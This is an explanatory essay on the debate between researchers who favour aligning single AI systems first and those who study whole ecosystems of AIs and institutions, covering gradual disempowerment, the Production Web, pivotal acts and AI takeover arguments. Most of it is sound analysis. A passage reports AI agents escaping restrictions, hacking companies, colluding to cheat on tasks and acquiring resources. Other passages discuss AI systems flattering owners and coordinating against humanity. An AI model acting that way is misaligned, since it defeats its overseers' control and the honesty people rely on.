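# Skeptics of ecosystem-level AI alignment and the case for aligning single systems first

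## What the skeptics object to

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Most of it deals with one system at a time, covering how a developer can get a model to follow instructions, report honestly and accept correction, and how anyone could check that it does. *Single-system alignment* means making one AI system act as its operator intends. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the two websites where much of this debate takes place, also call it "single-single alignment", for one AI and one principal (the person or organization the AI acts for).

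That second name comes from a scheme in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They treat the relation between people and AI as delegation and classify cases by the number of people, then the number of AI systems, as single/single, single/multi, multi/single or multi/multi. An institution can count as a "single" human if it is organized well enough for an AI to treat it as one person. They say delegation goes well when people understand what the system will do, can tell it what they want, and can still shut it down or repair it when understanding and instruction fail.

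People who favor aligning single systems first often use two more terms. *Prosaic alignment*, Paul Christiano's phrase, is work on aligning AI built with present machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. An *alignment tax* is the extra cost, or loss of performance, from using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is high, a careful company loses business to a careless one, so companies may not align their systems even if they know how.

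Critch and Krueger worried that single/single delegation, which they did not consider easy, would soon give way to situations with many people and many AI systems. Once one party can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use the system. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this expectation the multiplicity thesis, and they leave open how well people would cope. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which was caused by competing firms' trading algorithms. They conclude only that it is wise to work on the multi/multi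 case in technical detail before it arrives.

Jan Kulveit and others made a stronger claim in 2022, when they founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. In their announcement, they call any point where two systems with different goals meet an "alignment interface", and say each interface has its own alignment problem. They say the standard approach picks one interface and assumes that the others are at most weakly connected to it. A typical example is the plan to align the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do) with its creators and trust it to handle politics afterwards. The group expects the problems to interact strongly. For example, a narrow AI that is good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics and geopolitics even if it served its operator perfectly.

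An *ecosystem-level framing* is any proposal to align the whole system of people, institutions and many AIs. Most such proposals assume a *multipolar* world, in which there are many powerful AI systems or owners and none dominates.

### Three proposals for the wider system

Kulveit's own proposal is the most theoretical. He uses the term *hierarchical agency* both for agents made up of smaller agents, as a firm is made up of people, and for the theory he wants of such agents. He explained it in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a lightly edited conversation with the language model Claude. He argues that these agents are everywhere and that AI safety lacks good mathematics for the relation between the whole and its parts. Game theory describes how two firms or two countries deal with each other, but Kulveit sees no equally good theory of how a firm deals with the people inside it.

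To tell a composite agent from many agents who happen to be in the same place, Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A group counts as an agent when treating it as one, with its own beliefs and goals, helps to predict it. Claude supplied the following examples, and Kulveit accepted them. A corporation usually passes because crediting it with a strategy and a view of its market helps to predict its next move. A random crowd fails because individual behavior and the physics of crowds predict it better. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit put the same test in terms of length: "the cat is chasing the mouse" is a very short description, while a physical account of the cat would be very long. He treats the test as a working rule and told Claude that he did not yet have a satisfactory answer to what makes something a real "superagent".

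Kulveit makes the connection to AI more plainly in his interview with Filan. A corporation's thinking already happens partly in human heads and partly in spreadsheets and other software, and nothing obvious stops it from moving more of that thinking to AI while remaining the same agent. Kulveit said that corporations and states treat people decently partly because they need people's brains, and he expects that decency to fade by default as the need does.

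*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power. Its central thesis is that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they depended on people's participation, and that nobody has noticed how much this matters because it has always been the case.

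Their example is a cup of coffee, which a customer in a rich country can reliably buy because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running. The economy looks helpful to customers because they have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payment for labor has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers, and the economy loses its main reason to produce what they want.

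People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this control weakens as the systems depend less on human labor. A strike has little force when the employer can replace workers with AI, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People also can't count on one system to correct another, since companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion. In the mild version of this outcome, people remain well off but have a shrinking share of influence. In the severe version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is rich by official measures.

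In the interview, Kulveit supported the claim that institutions neglect people they do not need by pointing to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are resource-rich and democratic. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before the wealth arrived, and that single countries are weak evidence about an average. His reply helps the skeptics a little, because today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AI wealth arrived. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except oil revenue, while the scenario concerns a state that no longer needs them.

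Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They use "alignment" broadly, for the degree to which any system, such as an AI or an economy, satisfies what humans want. Their critics usually mean something narrower, so part of the dispute over whether "solving alignment" would be enough is about what the word means. A version of the argument also appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

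*Full-stack alignment* is the proposal to align AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that an AI perfectly aligned with the organization running it can still do harm if that organization's goals conflict with everyone else's. Lowe, Edelman and colleagues wrote more bluntly in an earlier workshop abstract that alignment "cannot be solved by focusing on a single system in isolation."

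Edelman and colleagues use social media as their example. A user wants meaningful connection, which the recommendation system measures as engagement, the company as daily active users, and investors as quarterly revenue. Each layer may succeed by its own measure while the user ends up scrolling compulsively. They attribute such failures to incentives that distort values from one layer to the next, shared goals that nobody manages to articulate, and democratic correction that takes years while technology changes much faster. They propose a richer way of representing what people value, which they call "thick models of value".

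The proposals share some authors (David Duvenaud co-wrote both the disempowerment and the full-stack papers), but they differ in kind. Hierarchical agency is a request for a theory, gradual disempowerment is a prediction, and full-stack alignment is a design program. A serious objection to one may therefore not apply to the others. If people keep control of the economy, for instance, the prediction fails, but recommendation systems can still treat compulsive use as a sign of connection.

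### Priority, redundancy and workability

Critics of ecosystem-level alignment make three complaints that rest on different premises. Summarizing them as a single objection, that the wider target is too diffuse, would obscure those differences, and few of the critics use that word. "Skeptics" is a label of convenience for people who make separate arguments and disagree with each other about how AI will develop.

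The objection about **priority** is that a single powerful system will decide the outcome before slower processes matter. Its strongest proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known statement of the danger they fear. Yudkowsky also replied to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in a comment under its announcement. He wrote that the interface between developers and one AI "appears to be hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. He granted that laboratories may leak their code and that governments do not understand what is happening. But he thought the skills for dealing with those problems had almost nothing in common with the skills for building an AGI that does not kill everyone, and that nobody had a reasonable plan for building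 one. He suspected that people were turning to problems that looked less unsolvable and drawing a neat diagram to connect them to the hard one, and he called the result "a simply bad paradigm".

Someone who accepts this can find the account of coffee and wages sound and still think the world it describes will never arrive. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *superintelligence of the gaps* applies the point to multipolar futures, arguing that once one power can out-strategize everyone else, weaker AIs matter only to the extent that power uses them. Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky that AI progress looks mostly continuous to him. If so, the strongest system at any moment would still be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, and politics would have become very strange well before superintelligence appeared.

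Skeptics who raise the **redundancy** complaint accept that slower, more crowded world, at least for the sake of argument. They claim that aligning single systems would remove most of the wider danger. People whose AI served them could ask it where things were heading and get a truthful answer, and they would have every reason to act on it. Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Carl Shulman, Ryan Greenblatt and Tom Davidson all argue along these lines, some of them in answer to Critch's Production Web, a story about automated companies that drift out of human control. Greenblatt adds the condition that the alignment tax must be small.

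The main concern that remains after this complaint is *power concentration*, in which a few people gain control and most lose it, rather than all humans losing it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of that scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. Preventing a few people from taking control of AI calls for different measures than preventing everyone from handing control to it, so the distinction matters in practice, even if it may seem academic to those who lose control.

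Priority and redundancy both support aligning single systems first, which is probably why people confuse them, but they are hard to reconcile as forecasts. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Kulveit guessed that the continuity of AI progress was also the deepest point of disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If he is right, two of the most prominent skeptics give similar advice despite conflicting expectations about the future, and evidence that AI progress is gradual would weaken Yudkowsky's argument but not Christiano's.

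The third complaint, **workability**, is that nobody has stated the wider problem precisely enough to make progress on it. A person can hold this view and still believe the danger is real. Davidson found the discussion of competitive pressure too abstract to assess and wanted specific cases, with some estimate of how strong the pressure would be. Kosoy questions whether "hierarchical" is the right frame. The most recent version of the complaint comes from outside the forums, in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which calls gradual scenarios "insufficiently sociologically specified". Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, so that society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He wants more social science in the scenarios, which would widen the subject further,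 and he does not advocate aligning single systems first.

Some proponents make a similar complaint. Edelman and colleagues warn that "sociotechnical alignment", a general name for alignment work that includes social factors, risks becoming an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. They propose full-stack alignment as a more precise goal.

Several critics also see value in the work they criticize. Davidson begins by listing things he likes about the disempowerment paper, including its point that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but would no longer have to once AI made their labor obsolete. Kosoy agrees with Kulveit that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. Jedlička considers the gradual scenarios a substantive contribution because they bring the economy, culture and politics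 into the analysis of AI risk. Yudkowsky is much harsher, but he wrote that he did not object to people working on AI governance as such, and only wished they were franker that it depends on a technical solution nobody has.

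## The MIRI argument that one powerful system decides the outcome

*AGI Ruin* explains why Yudkowsky prioritizes the first powerful AI above everything else. It is a list of more than forty numbered points, which he calls poorly organized. Many of them concern the failings of current training methods. A smaller group explains why those failings would decide everyone's fate, and these points form the following argument, with his numbers in parentheses.

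1. The standard for success is low (−2). Yudkowsky does not ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He would accept an AI that carries out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment."
2. Developers get one critical try (3). They can experiment on weaker systems, but if the first system capable of killing everyone is unaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
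3. Other developers set a time limit (4 and 5). The chips used to train AI (GPUs) are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the large developers all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. Building a weak, safe system doesn't help either, because someone else will build a stronger one.
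4. Someone must therefore use an aligned AI for a *pivotal act*, one large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI (6 and 7). Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's GPUs. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He thinks no AI weak enough to be harmless could do the job.
5. Having many superintelligences would not protect people (34 and 35). Yudkowsky expects them to reach agreements that humans can neither check nor join, so that twenty of them with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Setting one AI to check another's work would fail for the same reason.

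If all this is right, survival depends on whether developers can align the first system strong enough for a pivotal act.

### What the argument needs

Yudkowsky sets a lower standard for success than the people he criticizes. By the standard in *AGI Ruin*, the mild version of gradual disempowerment, in which people stay well off, is a success. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which outcomes count as failures, and forecasts of AI progress would not settle that part of the disagreement.

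The claim about one critical try does not favor technical work over institutional work. Christiano accepts it in his reply to the essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but denies that researchers can learn nothing beforehand. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and test whether they understand a network's internal workings. He worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one less.

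Ecosystem-level work is irrelevant only if two further things are true. First, power must end up with one system, or a group of systems acting as one, before slower changes in the economy and politics matter much. Second, institutions must have little influence over whether that system is aligned. Otherwise, someone who expects a single AI to decide everything would still care about which company builds it, how long the company tests it and whether a government can stop the training run. Yudkowsky answers that extra care helps little when nobody knows what to do with it, and he doubts that the field could recognize progress if it made any.

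His point about cooperating superintelligences applies only to AIs whose goals leave people out. If each of the twenty served a different owner, every owner would have a representative in the bargain, and the danger would be war between them or neglect of everyone else. His point is a good reason not to rely on a balance of power among misaligned AIs, but it doesn't show that institutions would be unimportant if the AIs were aligned.

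### Routes around the hard problem

In a 2022 post, Soares applied a similar standard to other people's research, asking whether each of several plans dealt with what he calls the "sharp left turn", the moment when an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new domains but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

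Most of the post consists of dialogues with researchers whom Soares labels "imaginary". He warns that he has probably misunderstood the real researchers, and he did not get feedback from most of them, so the dialogues are better evidence of his views than of theirs.

Soares imagines Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for dividing AI into limited services, proposing a collection of narrow systems, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares replies that either the services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He adds that somebody else's undivided system will end the world first. He describes the plan as an attempt to "route around" the hard problem rather than solve it.

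The imaginary Andrew Critch wants the leading laboratories to agree not to race or cut corners, and then wants governments to regulate AI worldwide. The real Critch makes a different argument, about competition among automated companies. Soares thought the chance of an agreement between laboratories had passed in about 2015. He endorsed attempts to form an alliance because it would relieve the time pressure. But its leaders would still need to tell good plans from bad ones and to act before outsiders built something lethal, so he did not consider it an attempt at the technical problem. He said much the same about global regulation, writing that good enough coordination would be a way to win but that the world was nowhere near it. He suggested that people who believed in it practice on pandemic preparedness.

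Soares's criticism applies to most single-system alignment work as well as to social approaches. His tally lists nine approaches that either assume the key problems away or hope to avoid them, and six of these are ideas about how to train or question a single system. They include training AIs to be truthful and training a second system to report what the first one knows. A reader persuaded by Soares would therefore have no reason to move from institutional research to the typical alignment project of 2022.

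In the same post, Rob Bensinger, who helped edit it, criticized a plan by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher. Armstrong had planned to sell alignment as a service for limited commercial AI and gradually upgrade it. For instance, an image classifier would ask for guidance when a picture was ambiguous. Bensinger objected that making a classifier cautious and making an AGI safe are different problems, like building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. He wrote that using "alignment" for "the broader, fuzzier goal" could distract people from the core difficulties and give them a false sense of progress.

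Bensinger was writing about narrow commercial AI, so his warning applies to ecosystem-level alignment only by analogy. The analogy holds for the use of the word "alignment", since a government could improve how it oversees recommendation systems and call the result alignment without getting closer to controlling a superintelligence. But the motives differ. Armstrong hoped his methods would scale up to AGI, while Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for single systems will be insufficient even if they work.

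### Would one system get far enough ahead?

Christiano's main objection is that the argument depends on a sudden jump in capability. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do and to get better at it gradually, with no threshold between harmless systems and unstoppable ones. By the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he argues, other AIs would already have transformed human research or killed people in "more boring ways". He also rejects the pivotal act, arguing that aligned AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up opportunities that a misaligned AI might have exploited. In his view, a laboratory strong enough to police the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would treat it as a mortal threat.

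Christiano thinks a sudden AI coup is quite possible, and that the world could become unrecognizable within years or even months of AI having large economic effects. Gradual progress in his sense may leave institutions very little time to adapt.

A leading developer's advantage depends on how much capability improves in the time it takes rivals to catch up. Suppose a rival is three months behind. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is thousands of times as capable. Even then, the leader has to turn its advantage into control before the three months are over, perhaps by breaking into its rivals' computers, and the rivals can join forces against it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down and the others catch up.

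AI that speeds up AI research would not by itself put one developer far ahead, because a company gains no lead from a speedup its rivals share. Christiano also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this doesn't remove the problem, because if people can't solve alignment, there is little reason to assume that AIs will. But he thinks it refutes the argument that self-improvement will quickly make AI lethal while alignment research makes no progress.

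If rivals catch up quickly, as Yudkowsky's time limit assumes, one system will dominate only if it acts before then. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in a December 2025 analysis that "catch-up" progress in algorithms, which lets developers match existing abilities with less computing power, might be as fast as sixtyfold per year. Progress that fast would make any lead short-lived.

A world with many AIs of similar strength would be safer in some ways. One misaligned system need not be fatal if the others could contain it, and developers could learn from the failure. But competition might favor AIs that devote fewer resources to people, so systems that started out aligned could become less aligned or be outcompeted. Ecosystem-level researchers have a similar fear. The defenses that keep a misaligned AI from crippling its rivals would also stop an aligned AI from carrying out a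 pivotal act.

Yudkowsky's argument could still hold among closely competing AIs if they joined together. Christiano doubts that early systems would cooperate by reading each other's code, because he expects the code to be too messy. He adds that using one AI to check another need not depend on either system's goals, because developers can train systems to raise compelling objections to each other's proposals.

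Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and reach the internet in May 2026, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents chose leaders and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. AIs therefore don't need to be superintelligent to cooperate against their operators' wishes. But these agents all came from one company, so their behavior is weaker evidence about whether rival companies' systems would join forces. People also survived these events and learned about them, which is the kind of early warning Christiano expected. Soares, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that his model did not predict much more advance evidence than researchers already had.

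### From alignment research to an international halt

MIRI's priorities have changed since *AGI Ruin*. Its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists policy first, then public communication, then research. The policy work aims for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The research includes technical alignment work, which MIRI had become more pessimistic about finishing in time. In *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

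The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, brought the same position to a general audience. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates three claims in it: that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, that people may plausibly build it that way, and that the world should take dramatic action to stop until better methods exist. Harms agrees with a reviewer that the book's core argument does not depend on how fast AI improves. Christiano's objection therefore doesn't apply to the claim that superintelligence would be lethal, but it still applies to the claim that slower social changes won't matter first, because that claim is about timing.

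MIRI's governance researchers have worked out the policy in some detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several paths and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and then use it. One of the rejected paths leads to unilateral control over global AI development, which is about as close as a government strategy comes to a pivotal act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would stop dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. Soares, who had written in 2022 that global coordination could not be done, told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025) that the United States, China and other countries should join together to stop superintelligence.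 In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* described an organization that published daily AI news and lobbied for a global halt.

MIRI now prioritizes a halt over technical alignment in its public work, though it still considers alignment the problem someone must eventually solve. Harms, who does alignment research, says MIRI's greatest hope is that a global ban will give that research time to catch up.

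METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report partly supports MIRI's view that the technical problem remains unsolved. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to safeguards or alignment training. If that is correct, the main protection weakens as the models become more capable, and developers have no finished method for aligning a single system to hand to the rest of society.

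The change of strategy weakens the claim that the technical problem is the only bottleneck. MIRI's argument used to treat politics as a distraction, but its plan now depends first on whether governments can agree on a ban, monitor each other and enforce it. Fast catch-up progress makes enforcement harder because each year developers need less computing power to do something dangerous. *AGI Ruin* named a worldwide stop to hardware and software progress as the one exception to its time limit, and MIRI is now campaigning for something close to that.

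That is only a partial concession to ecosystem-level researchers. A treaty that forbids certain training runs needs inspectors and political will, not Kulveit's theory of hierarchical agency or a better way of representing what people value. Yudkowsky could support the treaty and still think those projects are a poor use of alignment researchers' time. A halt at today's level would also leave existing AI in use, so companies could keep replacing workers with it.

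Harms also acknowledges the slower danger, treating it as one more way for things to go wrong. In his reply to the review of the book, he complains that the reviewer's route to catastrophe neglects the risk that people will be "gradually disempowered, outcompeted, or driven to sacrifice our humanity to keep up", and he recommends Christiano's writing on it. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* goes further toward the skeptics' position, arguing that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from people, would solve gradual disempowerment. The commenter adds that this is probably also true of corrigibility in Yudkowsky's sense, but not in Christiano's.

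## The argument that aligned single systems would remove most of the danger

Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, the redundancy complaint doesn't depend on one AI pulling far ahead of the rest. Three skeptics made much of the case for it in 2021, in replies to a post by Andrew Critch.

### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is to blame. In one, technology companies sell software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court, and regulators can't follow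 the transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, or with banks automating and keeping the companies' business, and the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and a person who wanders off soon catches up. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure, and Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough to stop it. He considers aligning the agents and easing the pressure complementary, and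 arguably both necessary.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AIs in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they don't pursue their owners' goals. The text supports her, since Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which early training shaped to produce productive business practices.

Kosoy did see two ways a world of many AIs might need extra technical work. AIs serving different users could reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, like herders overgrazing a common pasture. Aligned AIs might also have to compete with unaligned ones, so making them safe must not reduce their performance much. But she thought solving single-system alignment might also solve cooperation, since people could ask their aligned AIs to design more cooperative ones. An uncooperative AI would even have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it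 saw a small chance that its peers would do the same. Tom Davidson later described how this could fail. A country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of a rival country's AI before trusting it, and the rival country might refuse for fear of leaking secrets.

Christiano asked at what point an aligned firm would stop serving its shareholders. Such a firm would automate, trade and invest as fast as it could, but would hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked. If the whole economy were heading for disaster, its automated chief executive would tell the board. If food and oxygen ran short, the firm would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

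Critch answered that boards would give up control a little at a time. In his scenario, regular meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the automated executive to act without them. The executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owner "locally happy" while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment.

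This argument risks being true by definition. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, the word becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. Christiano mostly avoids this by naming signs that an owner could look for in advance, such as whether the system returns resources on request and whether it behaves well when nobody can check. By these standards, Critch's executive looks aligned at the start of the story, when it warns the board and follows orders, but not by the time the shareholders can't get their property back. Critch doesn't identify which decision causes the change.

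Carl Shulman objected that a handful of governments control much of the world's economy and even more of its AI and computing industries. If their AI advisers at least did not lie about the coming extermination of humanity, these governments' leaders would learn that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including them. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective single-system alignment seemed to eliminate "a supermajority of the risk". He acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, and that AI might let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it.

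Another commenter imagined two military AIs that are honest but bad at bargaining. Each persuades its government, in good faith, to commit to automatic retaliation, and a war follows too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that governments would give such incompetent systems irreversible control. The commenter replied that leaders might wrongly assume that a system that excelled at other tasks also excelled at bargaining. An honest AI can't warn its government about dangers it doesn't foresee, so Shulman's argument holds only if the AIs are competent as well as aligned.

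Critch was not persuaded. He put the chance at 10% or more this century of a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Both figures are personal judgments, and he said they had fallen significantly over the previous three years. They are roughly the reverse of Yudkowsky's expectations, which helps explain why Critch would have the next researcher work on bargaining. He also expected large technology companies to work hard on alignment because they want their systems to follow instructions.

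### How much would people lose to faster competitors?

Critch feared that organizations that want only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that spend something on people. Christiano agreed that they would, but only very slowly. He wrote that if the average saving rate is 99% and yours is 95%, your share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

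The calculation supports his argument more strongly than he claimed. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, 10,000-fold growth multiplies your share by 10,000^(−0.04/0.99), or about 0.69, where 0.04 is the gap between the two saving rates and 0.99 is the average rate. Your share would halve only after the economy had grown roughly 28-million-fold.

The result assumes that people can live on 5% of their income and that their investments earn the same return as everyone else's. The first assumption is optimistic for anyone who starts with little capital. Critch's story casts doubt on the second, since his automated companies make better deals and make them faster. The same formula shows what happens when either assumption fails.

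| Compared with an economy that saves 99% and grows 10,000-fold | Share kept, relative to the start | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95%, same returns | 69% | about 6,900-fold |
| Saves 50%, same returns | 1% | about 105-fold |
| Saves 99%, returns 10% lower | 40% | about 4,000-fold |

People become far richer in every row, provided that their property rights survive. But a lasting 10% handicap in returns reduces their share by more than half, while a single payment of 10% would reduce it by only a tenth. The alignment tax therefore has to reduce annual growth only slightly. A board that insists on regular meetings with its automated executive accepts this kind of continuing drag on growth.

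Critch objected that Christiano treated "aligned" as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree, and that numbers very close to 1 are not safe to round up. If each of a million steps preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, only about 4 × 10^−44 of it (0.9999^(10^6)) would remain at the end, whereas rounding 0.9999 up to 1 would imply that nothing was lost.

That calculation assumes that nobody repairs the losses. If a review after each step restored 99.9% of what the step lost, about 90% of what people wanted would survive all million steps. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and a mostly aligned AI would presumably help its owner find and fix its remaining faults. In Critch's story, though, boards give up the reviews because of competition. His large number is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how much depends on whether people can keep checking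 under competitive pressure.

### Davidson's three domains

*Gradual Disempowerment* revived the dispute in 2025 by arguing that economies, states and cultures that no longer needed people would stop serving them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubted this would happen if developers could align individual systems with their intentions at little extra cost. He pointed to Kosoy's and Christiano's replies from 2021. But he worried that a few people might use aligned AI to seize power.

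Davidson made the longer case in what he called very rough notes, beginning with the economy. People would lose their wages, but those who own capital would still earn income from it, and AIs could invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition might hold those wages down to the cost of the computing power the AIs run on, because companies can quickly build more of it. If that failed, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson accepted that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so wealth would become concentrated, but not everyone would lose it.

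A commenter objected that even if human wages fell to subsistence level, monkeys would not be safe from human domination. Davidson replied that hardly any of the human economy exists to provide for monkeys, whereas an economy in which people held the spending money would still provide for people. He was more impressed by the suggestion that AI-run organizations could blur the line between business expenses and their own consumption, which would let them steer the economy toward their own preferences without reporting taxable income.

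On culture, he granted that AIs would produce most of what people watch and read, but argued that people would still decide what to consume. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative material, but others would see them doing badly and copy the people who were flourishing.

He agreed that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose labor they didn't need, but he couldn't see how the leaders themselves would lose power. Perhaps dozens of people control the few dominant countries and AI companies. He asked why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control when truthful AI could warn them. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

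Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies, governments and other institutions, which are less aligned with people than they appear. This makes "acting as its operator intends" ambiguous, because the operator could be the institution or the person in charge of it. A ministry's AI might faithfully follow the ministry's rules, budget targets and past decisions, and the minister could still find it hard to change course. Davidson assumes the AI would side with the minister, but that would depend on how the ministry set it up. Alignment techniques don't determine whom the AI should follow.

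Kulveit and his co-authors also argue that failures in the three domains can worsen each other. Davidson's defenses depend on each other too. His fallback for the economy is taxation, which needs a state that still serves its citizens, and his confidence about culture depends on people remaining rich. He acknowledged that strongly anti-human cultures could evolve if the arguments about the economy and the state were right.

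Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view. In it, competing companies find that customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful AIs make the companies look bad, so the companies stop offering them, and eventually their own staff have none to consult. Governments likewise choose AIs that justify what they already want to do. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but did not think the risk was large, because employees would have strong reasons to want the truth. The scenario is still a serious problem for Shulman's argument, because its developers don't build honest advisers even though they know how.

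### Leaving the problem to aligned AIs

Kosoy, Shulman and Davidson all argue at some point that aligned AIs could deal with the remaining danger. Kosoy would have them design cooperative AI, and Shulman expects them to do the technical research on many-agent systems once they are smart enough. Davidson also thinks timing favors postponing work on gradual disempowerment. An AI takeover or a coup may leave no chance to respond, while gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened, with much better tools than they have today.

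In *Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit answers that handing the problem to future AI is one way people avoid engaging with it. The hard part moves out of sight, like the pea in a shell game, but nobody has shown that it has become easier.

How well this answer works depends on the task. Designing a protocol by which two companies' AIs can verify a promise is technical work, and a capable, aligned AI could plausibly do it better than people can now. An AI could also quickly explain how to get a government to share wealth with citizens it no longer needs, but someone with power would have to ask for that advice and follow it despite disliking it. One commenter in the 2025 discussion noted that an AI which follows its owner's unwise preferences adds no wisdom. Even with excellent advisers of their own, citizens could lack the leverage to use the advice.

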